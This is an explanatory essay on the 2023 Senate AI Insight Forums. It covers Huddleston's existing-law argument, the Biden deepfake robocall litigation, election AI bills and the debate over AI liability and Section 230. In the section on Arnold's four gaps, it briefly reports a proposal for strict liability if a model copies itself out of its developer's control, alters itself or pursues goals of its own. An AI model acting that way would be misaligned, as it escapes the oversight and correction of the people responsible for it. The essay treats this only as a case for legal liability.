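# Jennifer Huddleston's 2023 statement to the Senate AI Insight Forums and the debate over existing law and AI liability

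## What Huddleston told the Senate, and at which forum

On 8 November 2023, Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gave US senators a short written statement about artificial intelligence and elections. She told them that before writing new rules for AI, they should ask where the harm they fear occurs and whether existing law already deals with it. The same question recurs in the American debate about AI liability (legal responsibility for a harm, usually met by paying the person harmed). Huddleston's statement is not about liability, which the senators discussed the same day in a different session with different guests.

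### The AI Insight Forums

Both sessions were part of the AI Insight Forums, nine closed discussions between senators and more than 150 invited experts in the autumn of 2023. The hosts were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In May 2024 the four, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, set out their conclusions in a policy document, the Senate AI roadmap. They wrote that AI does not fit neatly under any single committee, that they had wanted to complement the committees' work, and that they had moderated while the experts challenged one another. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said the legislators' job was to "listen and learn", after which the committees would take the lead.

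At a Senate hearing, unlike at the forums, senators question witnesses in public and the Senate prints the record. Huddleston had sent the Senate Rules Committee a similar statement for its September 2023 hearing on AI and elections, and it appears with the witnesses' testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-130*. The forums left a smaller public record, mostly the participants' written statements, which the roadmap's appendix links, plus the hosts' prepared remarks and whatever people told reporters afterwards. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the press was excluded from the first forum and complained that her colleagues were sitting there without asking anything. Senator Josh Hawley was disappointed that it was not "a real hearing". Schumer defended the forum by saying that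 senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field.

All the evidence places Huddleston at the elections forum, the fifth in the series, rather than the sixth, on privacy and liability. The heading of her statement, *AI, Elections & Democracy* (Huddleston, 2023), shows that she wrote it for the elections forum. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists her among that forum's 18 participants and lists nobody from Cato among the 16 at the liability forum. Axios, previewing the day, also named her as a participant in the elections forum. It gave the times as 10:30am to 12:30pm for elections and 2:30 to 4:30pm for liability. Schumer's greetings fit that schedule, since he opened the elections forum with "Good morning" in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) and wished the liability forum good afternoon in a second statement with the same title (2023). He split the elections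 forum into an hour on risks and an hour on how AI might improve democratic institutions.

A slip in Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, the fullest public account of the series, may have caused some confusion about which forum Huddleston attended. Miller's attendee lists, published on the website Tech Policy Press, also place Huddleston at the morning forum. But under the heading "Forum Six", Miller wrote that "Forum five" took place that afternoon and dealt with privacy and liability. A reader who sees that sentence and knows only that Huddleston attended the fifth forum will wrongly place her at the one on privacy and liability.

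### The statement, in order

Huddleston starts by describing how broad AI is. Her most basic definition is a computer or robot that performs tasks associated with human intelligence and discernment, so people already use AI when they dictate a text message or let an email program finish a sentence. She calls it a general-purpose technology, one with many possible applications, and warns that broad rules could affect everyday tools as well as future ones. How far a bill would reach depends on how it defines its terms, and Huddleston does not analyze any particular bill's definitions.

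Huddleston then describes AI's possible benefits. A chatbot could help a small business owner understand a complicated bill without hiring a consultant. AI could translate or caption election material for people whom campaigns and officials often miss. It could also make campaign advertisements cheaper by removing a disruption from a shot or checking the spelling in a script. She offers these as illustrations and gives no figures on how often campaigns do any of them. A few plausible examples are enough to support her point that altered content and deceptive content are different things.

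Huddleston then answers fears of disinformation with a historical comparison. "We have been here before", she writes, with the camera, which forced people to learn that a picture could mislead them. She argues that distrust of the media is older than both AI and social media, and that more scepticism might even be healthy if it makes people examine what they see. Her support for this is fairly thin. She cites a Gallup poll on low trust in the media, which is relevant to how old the problem is, and two policy writers, Jeffrey Westling and Taylor Barkley, on how society is likely to adapt. None of this evidence measures how quickly voters learn to spot a cloned voice, or what happens in an election held before they have learned.

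Huddleston objects to mandatory labels because the definition is so broad. Some people wanted a warning on all election content made with generative AI. She argues that a loosely worded rule would also cover photo filters and ordinary GIFs, and that voters would see the warning so often they would stop noticing it. She gave Miller a milder example, automatic captions on a campaign video. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy*, she asked whether a law is aimed at the tool or at a particular use of it, and said legislation would have to identify the relevant uses. This is a good argument against a badly drafted labeling rule, but it is much weaker against one confined to, say, realistic fake footage of a candidate, which she would need her other arguments to oppose.

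As an alternative to legislation she points to Google, which had decided to make political advertisers disclose their use of AI. Platforms can settle on different rules, she says, and change them as the technology changes, and good practice will emerge over time. There is some tension here, since Google's rule is itself a compulsory label, and an advertiser who wants to appear on Google has to comply. What separates the two cases for Huddleston is who makes the rule and how easily they can revise it. (The First Amendment also restrains the government and does not restrain Google.)

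Only then does she reach the passage that matters most for the wider debate. Existing law "does not get tossed out the window" when AI appears, she writes, and AI is "just a tool". Before regulating, legislators should consider two things:

1. Where does the harm occur? Often, she adds, it comes from a bad actor and not from the underlying technology.
2. Does existing law already address it?

Huddleston closes with the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including campaign advertising. A rule on AI in election material could conflict with it by silencing speakers or by requiring them to say something, as a label does. She was more explicit in her September statement to the Rules Committee, where she pointed out that truth-in-advertising laws do not apply to political advertisements and that government may intervene only narrowly and for a compelling reason, although a person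 defamed by an advertisement can still sue. This complicates the second question, because existing law may well not address a plain lie in a campaign advertisement. Huddleston would not treat that as a gap for Congress to fill, since much of the gap comes from the Constitution.

The statement does not mention liability, negligence or product law, and it does not oppose all new rules. Huddleston asks senators to think about how they can "educate as well as regulate", which assumes some regulation, and in September she said that any new rules should be narrow and tied to specific applications. She puts the burden on whoever wants a new rule to name the harm and explain why current law misses it. She does not say how large a gap in current law would justify a new rule. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, still included checking existing regulation among her principles for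 AI policy, but allowed that specific problems such as cybersecurity or the government's own use of AI may need a response.

### One robocall, two questions

Ten weeks after the forum, these questions could be tested on a real case. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state began receiving automated calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message told them to "save your vote for the November election" and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, used AI to generate the message, and companies supplied the means to send it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, counted nearly 10,000 illegal calls.

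The harm lay in Kramer's attempt to keep people from voting. The cloned voice made the attempt cheap and convincing, but a good human mimic reading the same script would have done the same kind of wrong. The case fits what Huddleston had told Miller about voter intimidation, that the bad actor who uses the technology is responsible for the act.

Did existing law address it? Several laws did, and the three federal ones date from 1965, 1991 and 2009.

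| Law | What it targets | Result for Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or trying to | Violation, on facts he never contested |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calls to homes in an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent | $500 per voter, tripled |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-a | Prerecorded political messages that omit who sent and paid for them | $1,000 per voter, tripled |
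| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-b | Knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from | $1,000 per voter, tripled |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | False caller identification with intent to defraud or harm | $6 million FCC penalty |
| State criminal charges | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Jury acquitted him |

Even so, the FCC settled the point in February 2024, ruling unanimously that robocalls with cloned voices were already illegal under the 30-year-old telephone statute, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 US Elections* (2024).

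David Inserra, a colleague of Huddleston's at Cato, has since used the case to support the existing-law view. He told a group of legislators that officials identified the fake and corrected it quickly, and that "existing systems and laws largely worked". That seems right about the prohibitions, but enforcement has been more mixed. The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued, and Kramer never answered the amended complaint, so the court took their factual allegations as true and nobody argued his side. In a recommendation to the district judge, the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private parties may sue under section 11(b), because other courts have split on the question. The three voters had all recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. The magistrate judge recommended awarding them $7,500 each, and the district judge accepted that recommendation, The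 Center Square reported. Kramer then said he would not pay the $22,500, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

So "address" can mean several things. An act can be illegal even if the person who did it is never convicted. A court can award damages without a conviction, and the defendant may never pay them. Huddleston's second question does not distinguish between these possibilities, so a senator could answer yes just because the act is illegal.

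The questions also leave open who pays when several companies contributed to the harm. The suit named Kramer, the two companies that placed the calls (Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation) and the telephone carrier, Lingo Telecom. Lingo maintained that it was a victim of the scheme and not a participant, according to the summary on Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer* page. It left the case in March 2025 after a settlement. The other two companies settled that May. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the call had the potential to intimidate voters, and they agreed to train staff, keep a signed attestation for every caller ID and have a person listen to each recorded message before a campaign goes out. The judgment orders no damages from them, and each side bore its own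 costs.

That left Kramer as the only defendant whom the court ordered to pay damages. No AI company was a party to the case, so the court did not consider whether the maker of a voice-cloning tool is liable to the people who get the calls. Identifying the bad actor and the statute that forbids the act does not settle how to divide the damages among a consultant, two calling companies, a carrier and a software firm. Nor does it help a voter collect from a bad actor who is bankrupt or abroad. Miller records that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the same difficulty for AI in general at the liability forum that afternoon.

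The first question also gets harder when nobody meant to deceive anyone. If a chatbot on a county's website gave voters the wrong election date, a statute like RSA 664:14-b, which requires a knowing misrepresentation, would not apply even if it covered websites. Huddleston's wording allows for such cases, since she says only that harm is "often" the work of a bad actor. When there is no bad actor, the argument moves to the general law of liability, and a few terms are needed to follow it.

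### The legal terms

An AI case usually involves a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which uses it in a product or service. The two may be the same company, but often are not.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A voter who sued over the chatbot would have to show that the developer or deployer owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it (by not testing the answers, for instance) and so caused her a loss that the law recognises. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for the harm however careful it was, so the dispute is mostly about whether it caused the harm and whether the rule applies to that kind of activity.

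Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products. American courts apply strict liability to some product claims and something close to negligence to others. A defect can be an error in making a particular item, a flaw in the design of the whole product line, or a missing warning. For AI, much depends on whether a court will treat a given piece of software as a product.

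Section 230 is a 1996 federal provision that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. If a user makes a fake recording and posts it on a social network, the provision usually protects the network but not the user. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* explains that the law is unclear on whether this protection extends to a company whose generative AI model creates the content. Courts may not have to resolve that question as often as people expected, because by April 2026 litigants were arguing many disputes over conversational AI on theories that do not depend on Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

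## Whether AI in elections needed its own rules

Damon Hewitt, head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, thought existing law was not enough, but he gave the elections forum the best evidence for relying on it. *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (2023) describes a robocall that used no AI. In the weeks before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent 85,000 calls, largely to Black Americans, warning that people who voted by mail would end up in a public database. The calls falsely claimed that police would use the database to execute warrants and that credit card companies would use it to collect debts. The Lawyers' Committee sued. A federal court ordered the calls to stop and later ruled that they violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act, a civil rights law from the 1870s.

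Hewitt argued for new law mostly on the grounds of scale and delay. Burkman and Wohl had paid a voice actor a few hundred dollars and spent $1,000 on distribution, a little over a cent per call. They chose whom to call by zip code. Hewitt expected their successors to buy lists of Black voters for as little as 8 cents a name, write in several languages and clone the voice of someone the listener trusts. By his figures, calls were already so cheap in 2020 that AI could hardly lower the cost. The calls he describes would be better targeted and more believable, but a threat against voters falls under the 1965 Act however believable it is.

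The objection about delay is harder to answer. The court's ruling came in March 2023, more than two years after the election. Hewitt asked the senators to imagine a false message on election day telling people that their polling place had lost power and that they could vote tomorrow. A judgment years later would not restore anyone's vote, and he called redress after the fact "woefully insufficient". Miller, who interviewed him, wrote that no federal legislation could address an AI-amplified version of the 2020 scheme. That now looks wrong, because the magistrate judge in the New Hampshire case applied the same section of the Voting Rights Act to a cloned voice, but Hewitt's written point about timing still holds.

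Hewitt wanted prevention. He wrote that developers and deployers should have a duty of care to offer safe and effective products, and should be liable if they don't, since no government could bring every enforcement action itself. This raised liability, the afternoon's subject, in the morning. But Hewitt gave the duty only one sentence, and didn't explain what care would mean for a voice-cloning company whose customer lies about his plans.

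### A narrower label

Huddleston had mainly objected to a warning on everything made with generative AI. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wanted a narrower rule. In *AI Insight Forum*, Norden (2023) proposed that Congress require campaigns, political action committees and other paid advertisers to label AI images, video and audio that depict candidates and events "in substantially misleading ways". He also proposed labels for some AI-written text, such as a campaign chatbot's messages to voters.

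That wording doesn't require a label for a caption or a cleaned-up shot, which removes most of the worry about label fatigue. It still raises a constitutional concern, because someone has to decide in the middle of a campaign what counts as substantially misleading. Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, also raised First Amendment objections at the forum.

Some of Norden's other proposals had little to do with AI specifically. He wanted Congress to restrict attempts to keep people from voting by knowingly spreading false information about how, when and where to vote. Such a law would cover lies written by a person as well as those generated by a chatbot. Norden could accept Huddleston's view that the harm comes from the liar and still think existing law is inadequate.

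Norden also addressed harms with no bad actor, which Huddleston's questions handle badly. Election offices had begun using chatbots to answer voters' questions, and he proposed federal standards and certification for AI in those offices, with monitoring once a system is in use. If a chatbot gave voters the wrong date, nobody would then have to prove that the county meant to do so.

The disagreement did not follow party lines. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in a personal capacity that campaigns' use of AI should be transparent, for example through labels and watermarks (marks in a file that identify it as AI-made). Frederick added that "Technology is not neutral", which nearly contradicts Huddleston's "just a tool". Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, favoured disclosure by campaigns and provenance systems, which record where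 a piece of content came from. But Chertoff (2023), in *AI Forum statement by Michael Chertoff*, doubted that laws against deepfakes would deter determined foreign states, a doubt that applies equally to existing laws.

The two state officials at the forum also differed. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, called for both federal and state laws, according to her office's *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023). Utah's lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, asked for no federal rule and wrote mostly about public trust. She credited an advertising campaign and open days at county clerks' offices with a nearly 10 percent increase in the number of people who trust Utah's elections, but did not explain how the state measured it. Her approach resembles Huddleston's request that senators educate as well as regulate.

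Apart from free speech concerns, there were practical doubts about whether labels would work. Adobe, whose content authenticity director was in the room, had been selling AI images of the Israel-Gaza war, marked as synthetic at the point of sale. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League told Miller that this marking doesn't stop all the harm once the images circulate online. Amy Cohen, who represented state election directors, wanted any verification mark to be readable by a person with no technical expertise. Her standard would rule out an invisible watermark but allow a disclaimer spoken in an advertisement.

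### Klobuchar's two bills

Senator Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Rules Committee, said after the forum that the country needed laws and could not rely on voluntary steps. Meta had announced that day that it would require advertisers to disclose AI in political ads. Klobuchar had already introduced the REAL Political Ads Act in May 2023. The bill, roughly the kind of rule Huddleston warned about, called for disclaimers on all political ads with AI-generated images or video.

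Klobuchar later took a narrower disclaimer bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, to the Senate floor with the Republican Lisa Murkowski. It applied to political ads "substantially generated" by AI and exempted minor uses such as color editing, cropping and cosmetic adjustments. Klobuchar said the exemption came from feedback at a Rules Committee hearing, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024). The argument about trivial uses therefore had some effect, though nobody can trace that effect to Huddleston in particular.

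Klobuchar's other bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would prohibit materially deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates. She introduced it in September 2023 with Republicans including Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. In her floor speech on the bill, recorded in *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), she described exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. She said a candidate depicted in a fake could sue the person responsible, but she did not include voters who believed the fake among those who could sue.

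The Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024 by a vote of 9 to 2 among the senators present. Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz voted against by proxy, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. One objection was that state laws might get an offending ad taken down faster than the federal process would.

The Senate AI Working Group published its AI roadmap the same month and endorsed neither bill in the passage on elections. It encouraged committees, developers and deployers to advance watermarking and provenance for election content. It also encouraged deployers and content providers to put "robust protections" in place before the election against AI content that is "objectively false", while protecting First Amendment rights, and pointed states to two federal toolkits for election officials. The passage contains no prohibition,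 mandatory disclaimer or penalty. Schumer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate that the two bills reflected good ideas from the roadmap. That overstated the connection, because the passage mostly encourages voluntary work.

On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent on both bills, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Deb Fischer, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected to both. She said the ban would catch ads made with ordinary editing programs and that its vague terms would chill protected speech. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with a bill limited to materially deceptive depictions. The second is stronger, because campaigns would certainly fight over what "materially deceptive" means. Against the disclaimer bill, she mainly argued that it resembled two earlier campaign-transparency bills that had failed,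 and she did not address its exemption for minor edits.

Klobuchar told the Senate that day that the forum had reached a consensus that federal legislation was necessary, but the written statements don't show one. Huddleston thought many of the harms were probably already covered by existing law, and Henderson asked for no legislation. Schumer was more careful in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), where he spoke of creating and enforcing "guardrails", a word that can include company policies.

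The ban returned in the next Congress but had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Other bills include the U.S. Congress' *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley and four colleagues, which would prohibit false AI-generated election media and stop officials from removing names from the voting rolls based on unverified voter-challenge databases. Norden had described this danger in 2023, when he warned that activists could use AI to challenge voters in bulk.

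### What the robocall shows about the bills

Both sides cite the fake Biden call of January 2024. The FCC ruled on cloned voices within weeks, but the penalties took months. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reported that the carrier Lingo Telecom agreed to pay a $1 million fine in August 2024. The FCC penalized Kramer in September.

The criminal case took longer and failed. Voter suppression carried a sentence of three and a half to seven years, according to Fortune (2024), and impersonating a candidate up to one year. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that Kramer, who admitted arranging the calls, was acquitted in June 2025. The charges did not depend on how he made the voice, so the acquittal is not evidence of a gap in the law that only an AI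 statute could fill.

The civil judgment came in November 2025, 22 months after the calls. Kramer, who planned the scheme, told reporters that he had not responded to the suit because the jury had already acquitted him, and he refused to pay either the FCC's penalty or the voters' damages, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The carrier, by contrast, agreed to pay. This is a slight problem for Huddleston's focus on the bad actor, because enforcement may be much easier against a phone company, which has a business to protect and must deal with its regulator again, than against a consultant who ignores the court.

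Klobuchar's bills probably would not have helped much. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Free Speech For People, the calls also carried a false caller ID that made them appear to come from a well-known New Hampshire Democrat. Someone willing to do that would be unlikely to have added a disclaimer. The ban would have let Biden sue, but Kramer could have ignored that suit too. A federal ban might have given a company a clearer reason to refuse the job, but the calls were already illegal when the companies carried them.

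The bills matter more for deception by people who otherwise obey the law, such as a campaign that runs a realistic fake of its opponent. Existing law covers little of this. In her September 2023 statement to the Rules Committee, Huddleston said the rules of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, still apply when people use AI. She also opposed licensing regimes and compared deepfakes to spam, an annoyance that people learn to discount. She asked legislators to check whether outdated rules were blocking a better technical solution, so her approach could lead to repealing existing rules as well as relying on them.

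The FEC took much the same view in September 2024, when it declined to write a new rule for AI and relied on its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which applies whatever technology a person uses. Except for a provision on fraudulent fundraising, though, the ban binds only candidates and their employees or agents, who may not pretend to act for another candidate or party in a damaging way. Kramer had done work for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but said he acted alone, according to Fortune. If he did, the main part of the rule would not have covered him. It also doesn't clearly cover an independent group that fakes a candidate's confession.

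### The states go first

While Congress stalled, states passed their own laws on AI in elections. Klobuchar counted 18 states with such laws by July 2024. A later survey on the Utah Legislature's website lists more than 20 states, including New Hampshire, that require disclosure on AI-generated election media. Minnesota and Texas instead prohibit certain AI content for a set period before an election (90 days in Minnesota).

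The best-known constitutional test came from California. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her appear to mock her own candidacy. Klobuchar told the Senate that her ban would not apply to the video because it was parody, but that it should carry a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who made the video, sued over a state law that restricted deceptive election content and required even parody to carry a label in type as large as the largest on the screen. In *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, noting that the label would fill the whole screen on Kohls's video. He struck the law down under the First Amendment in August 2025.

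That decision supports Huddleston and Cohn on the constitutional risk and shows that the problems begin with parody, but it does not determine whether every labeling requirement is constitutional. Klobuchar argued that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws, and a short notice on a paid advertisement burdens the speaker far less than one that covers the picture. A district court's decision also does not bind courts in other states.

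### Reach, belief and votes

Much of the argument in 2023 did not distinguish between how widely a fake is shared, whether people believe it and whether it changes votes. The FCC's count of the New Hampshire calls measures reach. The three voters who sued saw through the fake, but that is little evidence of how many others believed it. Kramer pointed out that Biden won the primary by a wide margin as a write-in candidate. The calls are therefore unlikely to have changed the winner, but the margin is not a measure of how many people stayed at home.

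An attempt to intimidate voters is enough to violate the Voting Rights Act, so uncertainty about how fakes affect voters hardly matters to enforcing that law. But a government needs a compelling reason for a new restriction on political speech, and the case for banning unlabeled fakes is weaker if few people believe them or if belief seldom changes a vote.

The evidence from 2024 favours the participants who were less alarmed. The Brennan Center for Justice, Norden's organisation, reviewed that year's elections and concluded that the worst-case scenarios had not happened and that it would be a stretch to say AI had transformed the elections. It added that AI did play a role few could have imagined two years earlier, and that some uses might come to light only months or years later. Klobuchar's "hair-on-fire moment" looks overstated for that election. But the review covers only one election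 cycle and the tools of 2024, and it doesn't show whether voters had adapted, as Huddleston predicted, or campaigns hadn't tried very hard to use AI.

Utah's politics on AI in elections has shifted since the forum. During the state's 2024 governor's race, a video on social media appeared to show Governor Spencer Cox, under whom Henderson serves, admitting to forging signatures. In August 2026 state lawmakers were still looking for ways to keep AI out of elections, too late for that year's midterms, according to KUER's *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (2026). The legislature had already unanimously passed a disclosure law, but lawmakers evidently did not consider labels enough.

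## What the privacy and liability forum heard that afternoon

At the privacy and liability forum, Schumer and Young led an hour on privacy, and Schumer left the hour on liability to Heinrich and Rounds. Huddleston was not there, but several participants took up her second question, whether existing law already addresses the harm, in their written statements. Most thought existing law would handle some AI harms, but they disagreed over how many and over what Congress should do about the rest.

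### How far existing law would stretch

Gary Shapiro, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,300 member companies, had the most confidence in existing law. Shapiro (2023), in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, called product liability law "well-suited" to AI and pointed out that courts had spent decades fitting it to new technologies. He still asked for guidelines that would shield AI innovators from frivolous lawsuits, and his association's policy framework offers a safe harbor (protection for those who meet set conditions) to companies that certify their own compliance with an accepted risk management standard. If that protection extends to lawsuits, the companies would be better off than under existing law.

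Stuart Ingis, chairman of the law firm Venable, addressed liability in one sentence of *Statement of Stu Ingis* (Ingis, 2023). He warned against a chilling effect on innovation and preferred codes of practice that companies develop together. He did not say whether existing law was enough.

Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a group that promotes free expression and an open internet, came closest to Huddleston's method. He told the senators to look first at the harm, see whether an existing liability regime applies, and avoid making AI policy where existing policy is sufficient. His main example was copyright, where decades of court decisions have balanced liability against exceptions. But he also wanted an expert agency for digital platforms, with authority over AI systems. It could write safe harbors and help other agencies apply their own laws. He argued that any regulation is only as effective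 as the government's ability to understand and enforce it. Huddleston's second question is about what the law covers, and it leaves out who would enforce it and with what expertise.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology agreed that Congress need not create a liability regime "out of whole cloth". *Statement of Samir Jain* (2023) lists civil rights law, the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, and torts such as fraud and defamation, all of which still apply when someone uses AI. Jain saw two weaknesses in relying on existing law. Companies that build or deploy AI can argue that an older law doesn't cover their kind of entity, and people may never learn that an AI system harmed them. He described how Xerox found that employees who lived far away were more likely to quit, realised that these employees tended to come from lower-income neighbourhoods,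 and decided not to screen applicants by commuting time. If a hiring system had screened by commuting time unnoticed, a rejected applicant might have had a good discrimination claim without knowing it.

The trial lawyers, who bring such claims for a living, wanted to keep existing law and make it easier to use. The American Association for Justice asked Congress to preserve state law, define the harms that people can sue over, and ban forced arbitration, in which contract terms send future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration matters to anyone who relies on existing law, because a chatbot user with a sound negligence claim may have given up the right to take it to court by accepting the terms of service. Miller lists Linda Lipsen, the association's chief executive, among those present, while the Senate AI roadmap lists Sean Domnick, and the Senate filed the association's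 statement under his name. The statement names only the association, so it is best read as the association's own.

The association also objected that technology companies wanted to throw decades of car accident law "out the window" and treat every driverless crash as a product liability case. Huddleston had used nearly the same phrase that morning. The association thought victims would find product liability cases much harder to bring. Mutale Nkonde, founder of AI for the People, gave a reason in *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*. She wrote that in 47 states the injured person has to prove a design defect, and a consumer cannot see how an AI system works. She wanted companies to assess the impact of their systems before release and civil servants to be trained to read the assessments.

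### Arnold's four gaps

Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, gave the most detailed account of where existing law would fall short. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, Arnold (2023) granted that existing law would work well in some respects, compensating victims and pushing companies towards safer products. But courts can decide only the cases in front of them, and Arnold expected them to be slow to fill four gaps.

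One is deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a model to attack a water system is already liable, but liability is unlikely to deter someone who knows he is breaking the law. He may also have little money, so the victim will seek compensation from the company that built the model. But a court may treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the company's conduct and the harm. Arnold proposed strict liability for developers and some deployers when the harm comes from an attack on critical infrastructure or from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress had already done something similar for releases of hazardous chemicals. Developers would also have to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse and build safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

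Arnold treated model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as a special case of misuse, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot get the copy back. Congress could impose strict liability for harm that criminals do with stolen or openly released weights, or create a duty to keep weights secure. Arnold pointed out that if the law penalised only theft, a developer could escape liability by publishing the weights. A safe harbor or a limit to the largest developers might soften strict liability.

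Another gap arises because models sometimes have abilities their developers did not expect. Negligence usually covers only harm that a reasonable company could have foreseen, so a court may call harm from such an ability unforeseeable and leave the victim without compensation. Arnold's remedy depended on how easily the harm could be contained. For harm that is hard to reverse, such as disruption of a financial system, most of the duties should apply before release. For harm that a company can contain, the law should encourage it to find and fix the problem quickly. Developers would have to test for unexpected abilities, monitor models after release, report harm, and repair or withdraw a model that remained dangerous. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control, altered itself or pursued goals of its own, Arnold wanted strict liability, so that no company could defend itself by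 blaming the model.

Arnold also thought the law might put the cost on the wrong company. Victims tend to sue the business closest to them, which is often a small deployer with less power than the developer to prevent the harm. Arnold proposed letting victims recover the full amount from any responsible party, limiting contracts that push a developer's liability onto its customers, and declaring that AI systems are products. Courts had avoided deciding whether AI systems are products for over a decade. Product liability is mostly state law, but Arnold hoped a federal answer would prompt the states to settle the question.

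Congress itself might create the fourth gap, if a federal AI law displaced state liability law or if Section 230 protected the developers of generative models. Arnold asked that any federal legislation include a savings clause, a provision that preserves state remedies.

Much of this was a forecast. Arnold conceded that large-scale malicious threats had yet to materialise, and named no victim whom a court had turned away on these grounds. Still, the prediction relies on intervening causes and foreseeability, which are ordinary parts of negligence law. The remedy for the worst cases is less convincing. A company cannot pay more than it has, so strict liability for a biological attack deters it only up to that amount, and Arnold did not propose compulsory insurance.

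Huddleston and Arnold agree that the bad actor is usually already liable. But her second question doesn't cover Arnold's main worry, that a law could forbid the act without holding liable the company best able to prevent it.

### Whose words are a chatbot's?

According to Miller, the discussion of liability was mostly about Section 230, and many in the room thought it should not cover generative AI. Section 230 protects a service from liability for content that someone else provided, so the dispute is about who provides the content of a chatbot's answer.

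Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued for Section 230 protection. His *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on “Privacy and Liability”* compares AI summaries with search results. Suppose a web page falsely calls a dentist a fraud. Section 230 protects a search engine that shows the sentence in its results, and the dentist can sue whoever wrote the page. If the search engine used AI to summarise the same page for the same query, then without Section 230 the company could face a defamation suit for passing on the same accusation. Castro thought that treating nearly identical services so differently would discourage innovation and bring an influx of expensive lawsuits. His argument is strong when the summary is faithful, since whoever wrote the page remains liable either way.

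The case for protecting the company is much weaker when the model makes the accusation up. There is no original page or author, so protecting the company could leave the dentist with nobody to sue. Arnold thought the most sensible reading of Section 230 was that generative AI creates content rather than merely hosting it. Castro's proposed amendment would shield services and users from liability for content "automatically generated" from information that others provide. Nearly everything a language model writes draws on other people's text, so that wording could cover the invented accusation as well as the summary. It might also protect a user who carelessly publishes the result, whom Lewis would have held responsible.

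Participants' views on Section 230 did not always match their views on existing law in general. Castro warned against overreacting to AI but wanted Congress to change Section 230, because many legal observers believed it did not cover generative AI. Lewis wanted a new regulator but thought Section 230 already left generated content unprotected. Arnold wanted Congress to state explicitly that such content was unprotected, since the uncertainty might otherwise persist. The trial lawyers backed a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have done that.

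### Who pays for a harmful chatbot

Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, gave the senators a hypothetical case. A company that provides mental health services takes a model from a leading AI lab, fine-tunes it (trains it further for this purpose) and offers it as a chatbot to people who are struggling. If the chatbot's advice makes a user's condition worse, the question is whether the lab or the company should pay.

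There may be more defendants than these two. Jain pointed out that one business may compile the training data, another train the model, a third build the application and a fourth offer it to the public. He thought liability could depend on what caused the harm and who was best placed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and he told Miller that most participants agreed. On that principle, the lab should be liable if the harm came from the model's general tendency to invent facts and the lab was best able to fix it. The mental health company should be liable if it never tested the chatbot on people in crisis. A data supplier that sold harmful advice as professional counselling should be partly liable too. But the user sees only the chatbot, and she would probably have to sue to find out which of these happened.

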